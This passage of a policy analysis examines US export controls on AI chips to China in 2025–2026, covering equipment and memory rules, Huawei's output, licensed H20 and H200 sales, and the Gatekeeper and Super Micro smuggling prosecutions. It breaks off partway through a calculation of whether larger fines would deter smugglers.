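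BIS has also tried to stop China from making its own HBM by restricting what suppliers may send to advanced memory factories. In December 2024 it first defined these factories by the physical size of the memory cells they make. It set the limit at 0.0019 square micrometres, a theoretical figure based on an industry roadmap's dimensions for "18-nanometre" memory. Real factories making memory of that class used larger cells, so some escaped the control. Six weeks later BIS raised the limit to 0.0026 and added a test that covers any die with more than 3,000 vertical connections, a characteristic of HBM.

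### Lithography and other equipment

Chinese logic and memory factories need foreign equipment, above all for lithography. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML is the only company that makes them and has never delivered one to China. Chinese foundries use older machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

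These machines can still produce very fine circuits if the factory prints a layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. SMIC makes Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, this way. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the process in the 7-nanometre class. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. BIS therefore controls the better machines of this older type and, since January 2025, parts and software that sharpen their resolution or improve their alignment.

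The United States had restricted chipmaking tools for China since 2022, but a foreign company could often supply a similar tool. In December 2024 BIS extended its reach over foreign-made equipment with two rules. The first covers a list of the most important tools if they are going to China or another country under an arms embargo. The second covers nearly all other controlled chipmaking tools, but only for certain companies on the Entity List. BIS applied the second rule to 16 companies and added 140 to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

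A foreign tool can fall under these controls merely because it contains a chip made with American technology, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every tool contains one. Mondaq's article on memory concludes that the rules apply to virtually all chipmaking equipment in the world. In practice they cover less, because BIS exempted exports from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls.

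Factories can rename themselves or open under new owners, so a list of companies soon goes out of date. The January 2025 rule extended the second control to any factory, listed or not, that the supplier knows makes advanced logic or memory chips.

### Why yield matters

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. It depends on how many defects the process leaves and how large each die is, since a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. A simple textbook model is:

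yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Defects sharply reduce the yield of AI chips because the chips are large. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 55 per cent of 6-square-centimetre dies work. With 0.3 defects, only about 17 per cent do. For a die half that size, the same change reduces the yield from 74 to 41 per cent. These defect rates are illustrative, as foundries keep the real ones secret. A foundry with a somewhat higher defect rate can therefore make phone chips tolerably well but still have to discard most of the AI chips it makes.

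Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's process gives substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalent. Notebookcheck also says SMIC struggles with its 7-nanometre yields, which helps explain why TSMC's dies were so valuable to Huawei.

### How many chips China can make

The available figures for 2026 are mostly Huawei's production targets. The table converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total TPP. Huawei rates the 950PR at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, or half an H100's. The figures for the 910C come from Bloomberg's 2025 reporting, as summarised in Particle's *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

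| Source | Target for 2026 | H100-equivalents | Limiting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | About 750,000 Ascend 950PRs | About 380,000 | SMIC's capacity and yield |
| Particle | About 600,000 Ascend 910Cs | About 485,000 | Dependence on foreign dies and memory |
| Particle | Up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds | Up to about 650,000, if each equals half a 910C | Dependence on foreign dies and memory |

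These rows overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice. They also leave out Cambricon and other Chinese designers. The 950PR figure is probably the best guide to what Chinese factories can produce, because SMIC makes this new design, whereas 910Cs can use old dies from TSMC. If so, the dies Huawei got through Sophgo were equivalent to two to three years of 950PR production at the 2026 rate.

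Analysts disagree about what limits output. Tom's Hardware emphasises SMIC, while Patel, Notebookcheck and Downing point to memory. SMIC's plans allow a rough check. It aims to increase production at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Even if SMIC got only 20 good 950PRs from each wafer, it would need only about 3,000 wafers a month to make 750,000 in a year. So either SMIC gets far fewer good chips from each wafer, or it uses most of its advanced capacity for other products such as phone chips, or memory is the tighter limit. The delays at CXMT make memory the most likely explanation, though all three could be true.

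Huawei cannot meet demand for its chips. The price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20 per cent. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters but admitted that supply was falling short (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The earlier launch will do little for customers if Huawei can't make the chip in volume.

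### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls created a captive market for Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia's share of China's AI processor market has fallen to zero. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) describes Huawei and Cambricon as set to dominate the country's AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect local chips to take 90% of sales.

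Defenders reply that China would have done this anyway. In the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry "for decades". The record supports this, since the Chinese government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed the sale, so the controls are not the only reason for Nvidia's losses.

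But this reply shows only that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency before 2022, not that the controls made no difference to the pace. The same BIS document describes China responding to the equipment restrictions by building alternative factories and funding its own toolmakers. Whatever the government's ambitions, Tencent and ByteDance had good reason to keep buying Nvidia's better chips, and their orders from Huawei now help pay for its research.

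The effect on production is less clear. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so extra demand mostly raises its prices and profits in the short run. Those profits can pay for factories later, but the factories still need lithography machines and the chips still need HBM. This is a good argument for controlling equipment and memory along with chips, because a ban on chips alone would give Chinese manufacturers more customers without making it harder for them to expand.

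The critics' best case may be about software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and CANN, Huawei's rival to CUDA. To do this, it gave Huawei early access to the model, which it did not offer to Nvidia or AMD. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud businesses were offering V4 within hours of its release. This work requires no restricted machinery, and Chinese companies will keep the resulting software even if the United States lifts the controls.

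The hardware could also catch up. SMIC's longer-term goal is to make half a million advanced wafers a month by 2030, and Huawei is adding two factories of its own. These are ambitions, and SMIC would have to reach its goal without EUV machines. If it got even a fifth of the way and CXMT began making HBM in volume, Huawei could supply several times as many chips as it does now, and withholding Nvidia's chips would hurt China much less.

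## Licensed sales to China: the H20 and H200

China cannot yet make enough AI chips for itself, so its developers' computing power depends partly on which foreign chips they can legally buy. The US government changed its policy on these sales several times in 2025 without altering the performance thresholds.

### The H20 in 2025

The licence requirement the government placed on the H20 in April 2025 lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would again allow sales of the H20, along with the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

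The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, justified the reversal by saying that Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20 or better, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, disagreed. He wrote to Lutnick that the H20 was well ahead of anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, especially in its memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

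Lutnick had a case if we compare single chips, because Huawei's 910C has more than five times the H20's TPP. Moolenaar was considering quantity, and cited an estimate that SMIC would make only 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2025. If each has half the performance of a 910C, together they equal about 80,000 H100s in arithmetic capacity, compared with 194,000 for the H20s awaiting export that year. But the estimate leaves out Huawei's much larger stock of TSMC dies, which the company could use if it found enough memory for them.

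Moolenaar wanted a standard based on China's own production, not a new ban on the H20. American companies could sell chips that were at most slightly better than the best ones China makes in volume. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei for orders, and Chinese buyers would gain little they couldn't get at home. But officials would need a reliable estimate of Chinese production, and he and Lutnick could not agree on one even for the H20.

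In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales in return for licences. The condition was odd for an export control, because a payment does not make a chip less useful to a foreign military. It was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### The decision to allow the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the government would collect 25 per cent. He said AMD and Intel would get approval for similar chips.

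Allowing H200 sales was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200 is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic and nearly seven times as fast as an H20. It also has more memory than either, with 141 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. Leicht had defended H20 exports by arguing that China could not build a competitive frontier model with H20s alone. That argument does not apply to the H200, which is good for pre-training as well as inference.

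Trump said the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Trade probably mattered too, since the decision followed negotiations with Beijing, which had restricted exports of rare earths, minerals needed for a wide range of technology. Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the administration did not agree.

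Many in Congress objected. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bipartisan bill that would let Congress review sales of AI chips to China much as it reviews arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

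The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. But BIS now reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

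The manufacturers' specifications show which chips BIS had in mind:

| Chip | TPP (must be below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second (must be below 6,500) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

AMD's chip is less than 1 per cent below the TPP limit, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit two existing products. The limit on memory bandwidth partly closes the gap that Nvidia exploited with the H20. BIS still does not limit interconnect speed, although the exporter must report it.

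The rule also makes it hard to design a chip for China. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exports to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers since the chip's launch. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have a quota of zero. The quota for an older chip can be large. If American customers have received 1 million H200s, Nvidia may send 500,000 to China, and the limit rises with each further US sale. Even the full quota would not give China half of America's computing power, because American customers are also buying newer chips that China cannot have.

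The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. BIS allows for "normal lead times", so an order that takes as long as usual does not count as delayed.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. The buyer must have procedures to stop prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this rule would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing an open model it had trained on H200s. BIS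 would probably struggle to enforce the rule once the chips are in China.

Finally, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must carry out tests in the country on a sample from every shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the tests would verify the chips' performance and security, but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only technical specifications. A test could catch an exporter who shipped a better chip labelled as an H200, but it doesn't control who uses the chip afterwards.

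The rule covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that reach China from a third country (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). It also kept that presumption for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so ByteDance had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Malaysia. This is strange if the aim is to keep some control over the chips, since the United States has much more influence in Malaysia than in China.

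Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators that the Commerce Department shared its draft licence conditions with the company in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views, passed on their suggested edits, and explained their position on a call with US agencies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants. However, Alibaba and ByteDance were the buyers the conditions were supposed to constrain. Nobody has established whether the department adopted any of their edits.

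### How the government collects its 25 per cent

The government collects the 25 per cent charge as an import tariff, which is not part of the BIS rule. Trump imposed it separately under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national-security grounds. A legal summary on JD Supra treats the two measures as parts of one policy, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule.

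Nvidia has no commercial reason to send its H200s through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The testing requirement brings them there, and the tariff applies when they arrive. The US government probably requires this detour to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to their full price, it raised about $600 million.

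### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to publish licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000.

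The exact number was 879,868, over 21 applications as of 11 May 2026, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). BIS therefore approved about a quarter of the chips requested. The largest approvals that the press has reported went to four internet companies. The split between suppliers comes from Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*:

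| Buyer | Nvidia H200s | AMD MI325Xs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | About 75,000 | About 75,000 | About 150,000 |
| ByteDance | About 75,000 | About 75,000 | About 150,000 |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | | 75,000 |

BIS also approved 43,000 chips for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These six buyers account for about 60 per cent of the total.

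The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported in May that each licence had a limit of 75,000 H200s. Tencent and ByteDance got around the limit by applying through both suppliers.

Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms* cites a Washington Post report that nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's. If the remaining 300,000 were all MI325Xs, the approvals came to nearly 1 million H100-equivalents, about two and a half times what Huawei hoped to add in 2026 with its 950PR. For all these exports to stay within the 50 per cent limit, Nvidia must also have shipped at least 1.16 million H200s to American customers, and AMD about 600,000 MI325Xs. The public can't check the sales figures, which BIS holds.

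### What reached China

The committee's records list many of the approved orders as "not shipped". Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February.

On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia had still delivered none by mid-May. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

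Sales rose after that. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, or roughly 80,000 to 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Beijing was blocking large imports at the time, and Nvidia was under heavy political scrutiny in Washington. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before amid questions about a customer suspected of smuggling.

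Another report suggests that far more chips had left the United States. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 chips at the same assumed price would have brought in $15 billion or more. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sold, or the sources may have overstated the number. In either case, the mainland received a small part of what BIS had approved.

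### Beijing's restrictions

For most of 2026, the Chinese government restricted H200 sales to China more tightly than the US government did. China had already shown some hostility to the H20. At the end of July 2025, soon after the US allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip contained a back door, which Nvidia denied.

In early 2026 Beijing told technology companies to wait before buying H200s. By July it was offering Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek permission to buy limited quantities, according to CNA's summary of reporting by The Information. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import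 licences followed in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

The American rule makes it difficult to send the rest to a Chinese company's data centre in a place such as Singapore. Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export rules but is outside the mainland, which may be why so many chips ended up there.

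Beijing's approach makes sense as industrial policy. Chinese chips are least competitive in training, so developers get some Nvidia chips for that. Inference is easier to move to Huawei's hardware, and reserving it for Chinese suppliers gives them steady orders. But the policy raises developers' costs. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

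Chinese companies have also looked for chips that need no American licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules. At list prices, these orders were worth over $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October.

### The case for selling

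David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, feared that Huawei's chips would be everywhere in five years. The administration's main argument was that if Chinese companies could buy good American chips, they would order fewer from Huawei, which would then have less money to catch up. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025) describes this as the administration's position and quotes Stewart Baker, a former national-security official, who called the idea that H200s would keep China dependent "a delusion". He expected Beijing to keep building its own industry whatever Washington sold.

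So far the evidence favours Baker. The argument for selling the chips depends on Chinese buyers being free to choose Nvidia, and Beijing did not let them. By January 2026 Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Huawei also can't meet existing demand, so in the short run an imported H200 would probably add to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Once Huawei can make more chips than its customers want, competition from Nvidia could hurt it, but only if Beijing allows that competition.

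A related argument for the sales is that developers who train on Nvidia's chips stay tied to its CUDA software. Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This argument has held up better, because Beijing was still willing to admit Nvidia's chips for training. But DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips by April 2026, before any H200 arrived, so dependence on CUDA is weaker than it was.

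Chipmakers have argued since the first controls that Chinese revenue pays for American research, but this is not very convincing for Nvidia in 2026. Its licensed sales to China were about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, and it forecast higher total revenue for the next quarter while assuming no data-centre sales to China. Full access would have been worth much more, since 3.4 million chips at $25,000 each come to $85 billion. But Nvidia's interim chief executive says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that the company has a backlog of orders. If a sale to China takes up capacity that another customer would have paid for, it adds little to the research budget.

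### The case against selling

Opponents mainly argue that China's AI companies lack computing power more than anything else, so selling it to them gives away America's main advantage. A group of Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet, made this case in December 2025. They cited DeepSeek, which had said the week before that its "single biggest impediment" in competing with American rivals was that it could not get advanced American chips (IANS, *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry*, 2025).

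A company that wants chips has a reason to say this, but the prices support it. In late 2026, Chinese buyers were offering several times the normal price for H200 servers, even though Huawei was selling everything it could make. This is what one would expect if computing power were scarce, and it suggests that the nearly 1 million H100-equivalents BIS approved would have made a large difference if they had all arrived. China's shortage in that period was due partly to American controls and partly to its own government, which kept chips out.

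The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, opposes even limited sales (FDD, 2026). It argues that a modest supply of American chips relieves pressure on Chinese companies while the country completes its move to domestic hardware. Beijing's policy of admitting some H200s for training fits this account well. The sales, which the administration argued would hold Huawei back, could therefore make it easier for Chinese companies to switch to Huawei's chips.

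The second objection is that the chips will help China's military. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Warren pointed out in a letter that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications" (Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*).

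According to the licensing records, 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent, are for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing", according to Outlook India. But the January rule does not mention the Pentagon's list, so BIS could approve these companies without breaking its own conditions, unless it judged them to be military end users. Being on the list also doesn't show that a company would use its H200s for military work, and Alibaba and Tencent have huge commercial businesses that need the chips.

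Some less well-known buyers raise more concerns. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) recounts how New York Times reporters visited the listed addresses of two approved companies, New Matrix and Maginfra, and found empty offices. BIS had cleared both to assemble H200s into servers for other customers. New Matrix was 17 months old, and its main owners have ties to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. Analysts believe Maginfra is an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker listed for working with the Chinese military. Another approved company, Yindun, partly operates from a data centre owned by a firm whose cloud business serves a provincial defence bureau.

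This shows that buyer checks achieve little if the exporter has to rely on what a newly created company says about itself, though it doesn't prove that chips reached the military. The Affiliates Rule might have caught some of these firms, but BIS had suspended it by the time it granted the approvals, and it would have applied only where listed companies owned at least half. BIS also recorded that every proposed transfer carried little risk of diversion, which is hard to believe of a company with no staff at its address. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, which may explain part of this. Nvidia says the review took more than six months and came with strict conditions.

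Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist. The university could have got them from a licensed buyer or on the unofficial market, but only a purchase from a licensed buyer would be a failure of the licences.

The last objection is that selling chips to China leaves fewer for other customers. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in 2025 as part of a defence bill, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first, but Congress dropped it from the final law. BIS's January rule includes a similar promise by exporters. Whether they can keep it depends on whether they sell old stock, which uses no production capacity, or make new chips in factories that could be producing something else. Nvidia's first planned shipments were from stock. The stockpile in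 Hong Kong, if it is anywhere near 600,000 chips, is much larger than those shipments, and neither American nor Chinese developers can use the chips while they sit in a warehouse.

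## Two smuggling prosecutions

Few licensed H200s reached mainland China, and stronger chips such as the B200 stayed off limits, so Chinese buyers still had reason to buy smuggled chips. Two federal prosecutions give a detailed picture of the smuggling. One involves small trading firms in the United States, and the other involves a co-founder of a major AI server maker.

### Operation Gatekeeper

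On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling Nvidia chips to China, in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them, and more than $50 million came from China to help pay for the scheme. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 to 6,400 chips.

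Much less than that reached China. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a local news report from Texas, says Hsu and his company paid a supplier in North Carolina only $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash over the whole investigation.

Prosecutors charged two other men, who have not been convicted. Benlin Yuan runs the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong owns a technology company in New York. Both allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm and a Chinese AI company. In the complaint against Gong, prosecutors allege that buyers falsely claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports need no licence. Gong's workers then allegedly replaced Nvidia's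 labels with those of a fake company, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how it first found the network. It alleged that Yuan discussed what story to tell the authorities to get detained equipment released, which implies that officers had stopped at least one shipment before they arrested him. Much of the alleged activity took place in American warehouses, where federal agents can search buildings and hold cargo without asking a foreign government for help.

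The announcement came on the day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026). Exporting an H200 without a licence remained a crime, but prosecutors may now find it harder to persuade a judge that a smuggled H200 did grave harm, since the government licenses exports of the same chip.

The court was due to sentence Hsu on 18 February 2026. It is unclear whether that happened, and the charges against Yuan and Gong may still be pending.

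### The Super Micro case

Super Micro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with it:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer"

The indictment, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the company, which then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False documents led Super Micro's compliance staff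 to believe that the Southeast Asian company was the real user.

That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million of these servers went to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025. It gives no figure for diversions at other times, though news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. If a server with eight chips cost $300,000, $510 million would buy about 1,700 servers containing 13,600 chips, more than twice as many as Hsu and his associates tried to export in eight months.

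After those shipments, Super Micro audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. The defendants allegedly prepared by filling the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked real but did not work. They allegedly reused some of these when the Commerce Department came to inspect. Security cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment dates this to December 2025 and also accuses Sun of lying to a Commerce officer.

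The Justice Department has not said what first raised suspicion. The Commerce inspection may have started the investigation, or officials may have inspected because they already suspected the buyer. The inspection came about seven months after the spring shipments, too late to keep those servers out of China, but the attempt to fool the inspectors gave prosecutors some of their most vivid evidence.

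Sun at first denied the charges but pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three original counts and a fourth, for conspiring to obstruct justice. His plea was part of a deal, and *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that nobody has disclosed whether he agreed to cooperate. His sentencing is due in September 2027, which would leave time for him to testify against Liaw first.

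Sun has pleaded guilty, but prosecutors must still prove their case against Liaw, who pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The judge first set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026 but has reportedly moved it to March 2027. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Ron Patel, 2026) attributes the delay to a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that Liaw's lawyer thought might matter to the defence. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that prosecutors suspect the company.

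Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in March that the alleged conduct broke its own rules, and in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. American courts can hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do at work if they act partly for its benefit, so neither point is a complete defence. But prosecutors say the defendants deceived Super Micro's compliance staff, which would make a case against the company harder.

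The individual defendants in the two cases stand as follows:

| Defendant | Charges | Maximum prison term on the most serious charge | Plea or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Smuggling and unlawful exports | 10 years | Pleaded guilty |
| Yuan | Conspiracy to violate export-control law | 20 years | Arrested November 2025 |
| Gong | Conspiracy to smuggle | 10 years | Arrested December 2025 |
| Liaw | Conspiracies to violate export-control law, smuggle and defraud the United States | 20 years | Pleaded not guilty |
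| Chang | Same as Liaw | 20 years | Has not appeared in court |
| Sun | Same as Liaw, plus conspiracy to obstruct justice | 20 years | Pleaded guilty |

### What the law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) allows both criminal and administrative penalties. Prosecutors bring criminal charges against people who break the rules wilfully. Each criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. Prosecutors often add charges under general laws against smuggling, conspiracy and false statements, and they can ask a court to confiscate the proceeds.

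Sentences can be far below the maximum. In June 2026, a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

BIS imposes administrative penalties itself, often without having to show that the exporter meant to break the law. The maximum fine for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value is greater for any transaction above about $187,000, which includes almost any sale of AI servers.

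BIS can also revoke a company's licences or ban it from exporting. If it thinks a violation is about to happen or is under way, it can impose a temporary ban of up to 180 days without first hearing the company. After a criminal conviction, the ban can last up to ten years. Other businesses are not allowed to take part in exports with a banned company, so a ban could cost a server maker that sells worldwide more than any fine. A ban does much less harm to the owners of a small trading firm, who can close it and start another.

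### Would larger fines deter smugglers?

David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, said in written testimony to a House subcommittee on 24 February 2026 that the fines were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). He compared ECRA's fixed maximum of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million that the government can impose for an unlawful arms export. This comparison is weak for AI chips, because BIS can already fine a company $20 million over a $10 million shipment.

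Answering Keith Self, a Texas Republican, at the hearing, Peters went further and suggested that penalties could begin at four times the value of the transaction, or be "dramatically higher", according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*, a report on the Indian news site Mangalorean. Self had already introduced a bill to raise the maximum penalty to four times the value or $1.2 million (Congressman Keith Self, 2025).

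A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a seller makes a 30 per cent profit on a smuggled shipment. If the authorities catch it, it loses that profit and pays a fine. Write V for the value of the shipment, k for the fine as a multiple of that value, and p for the probability of detection:

expected gain = (1 − p) × 0.3V − p × kV

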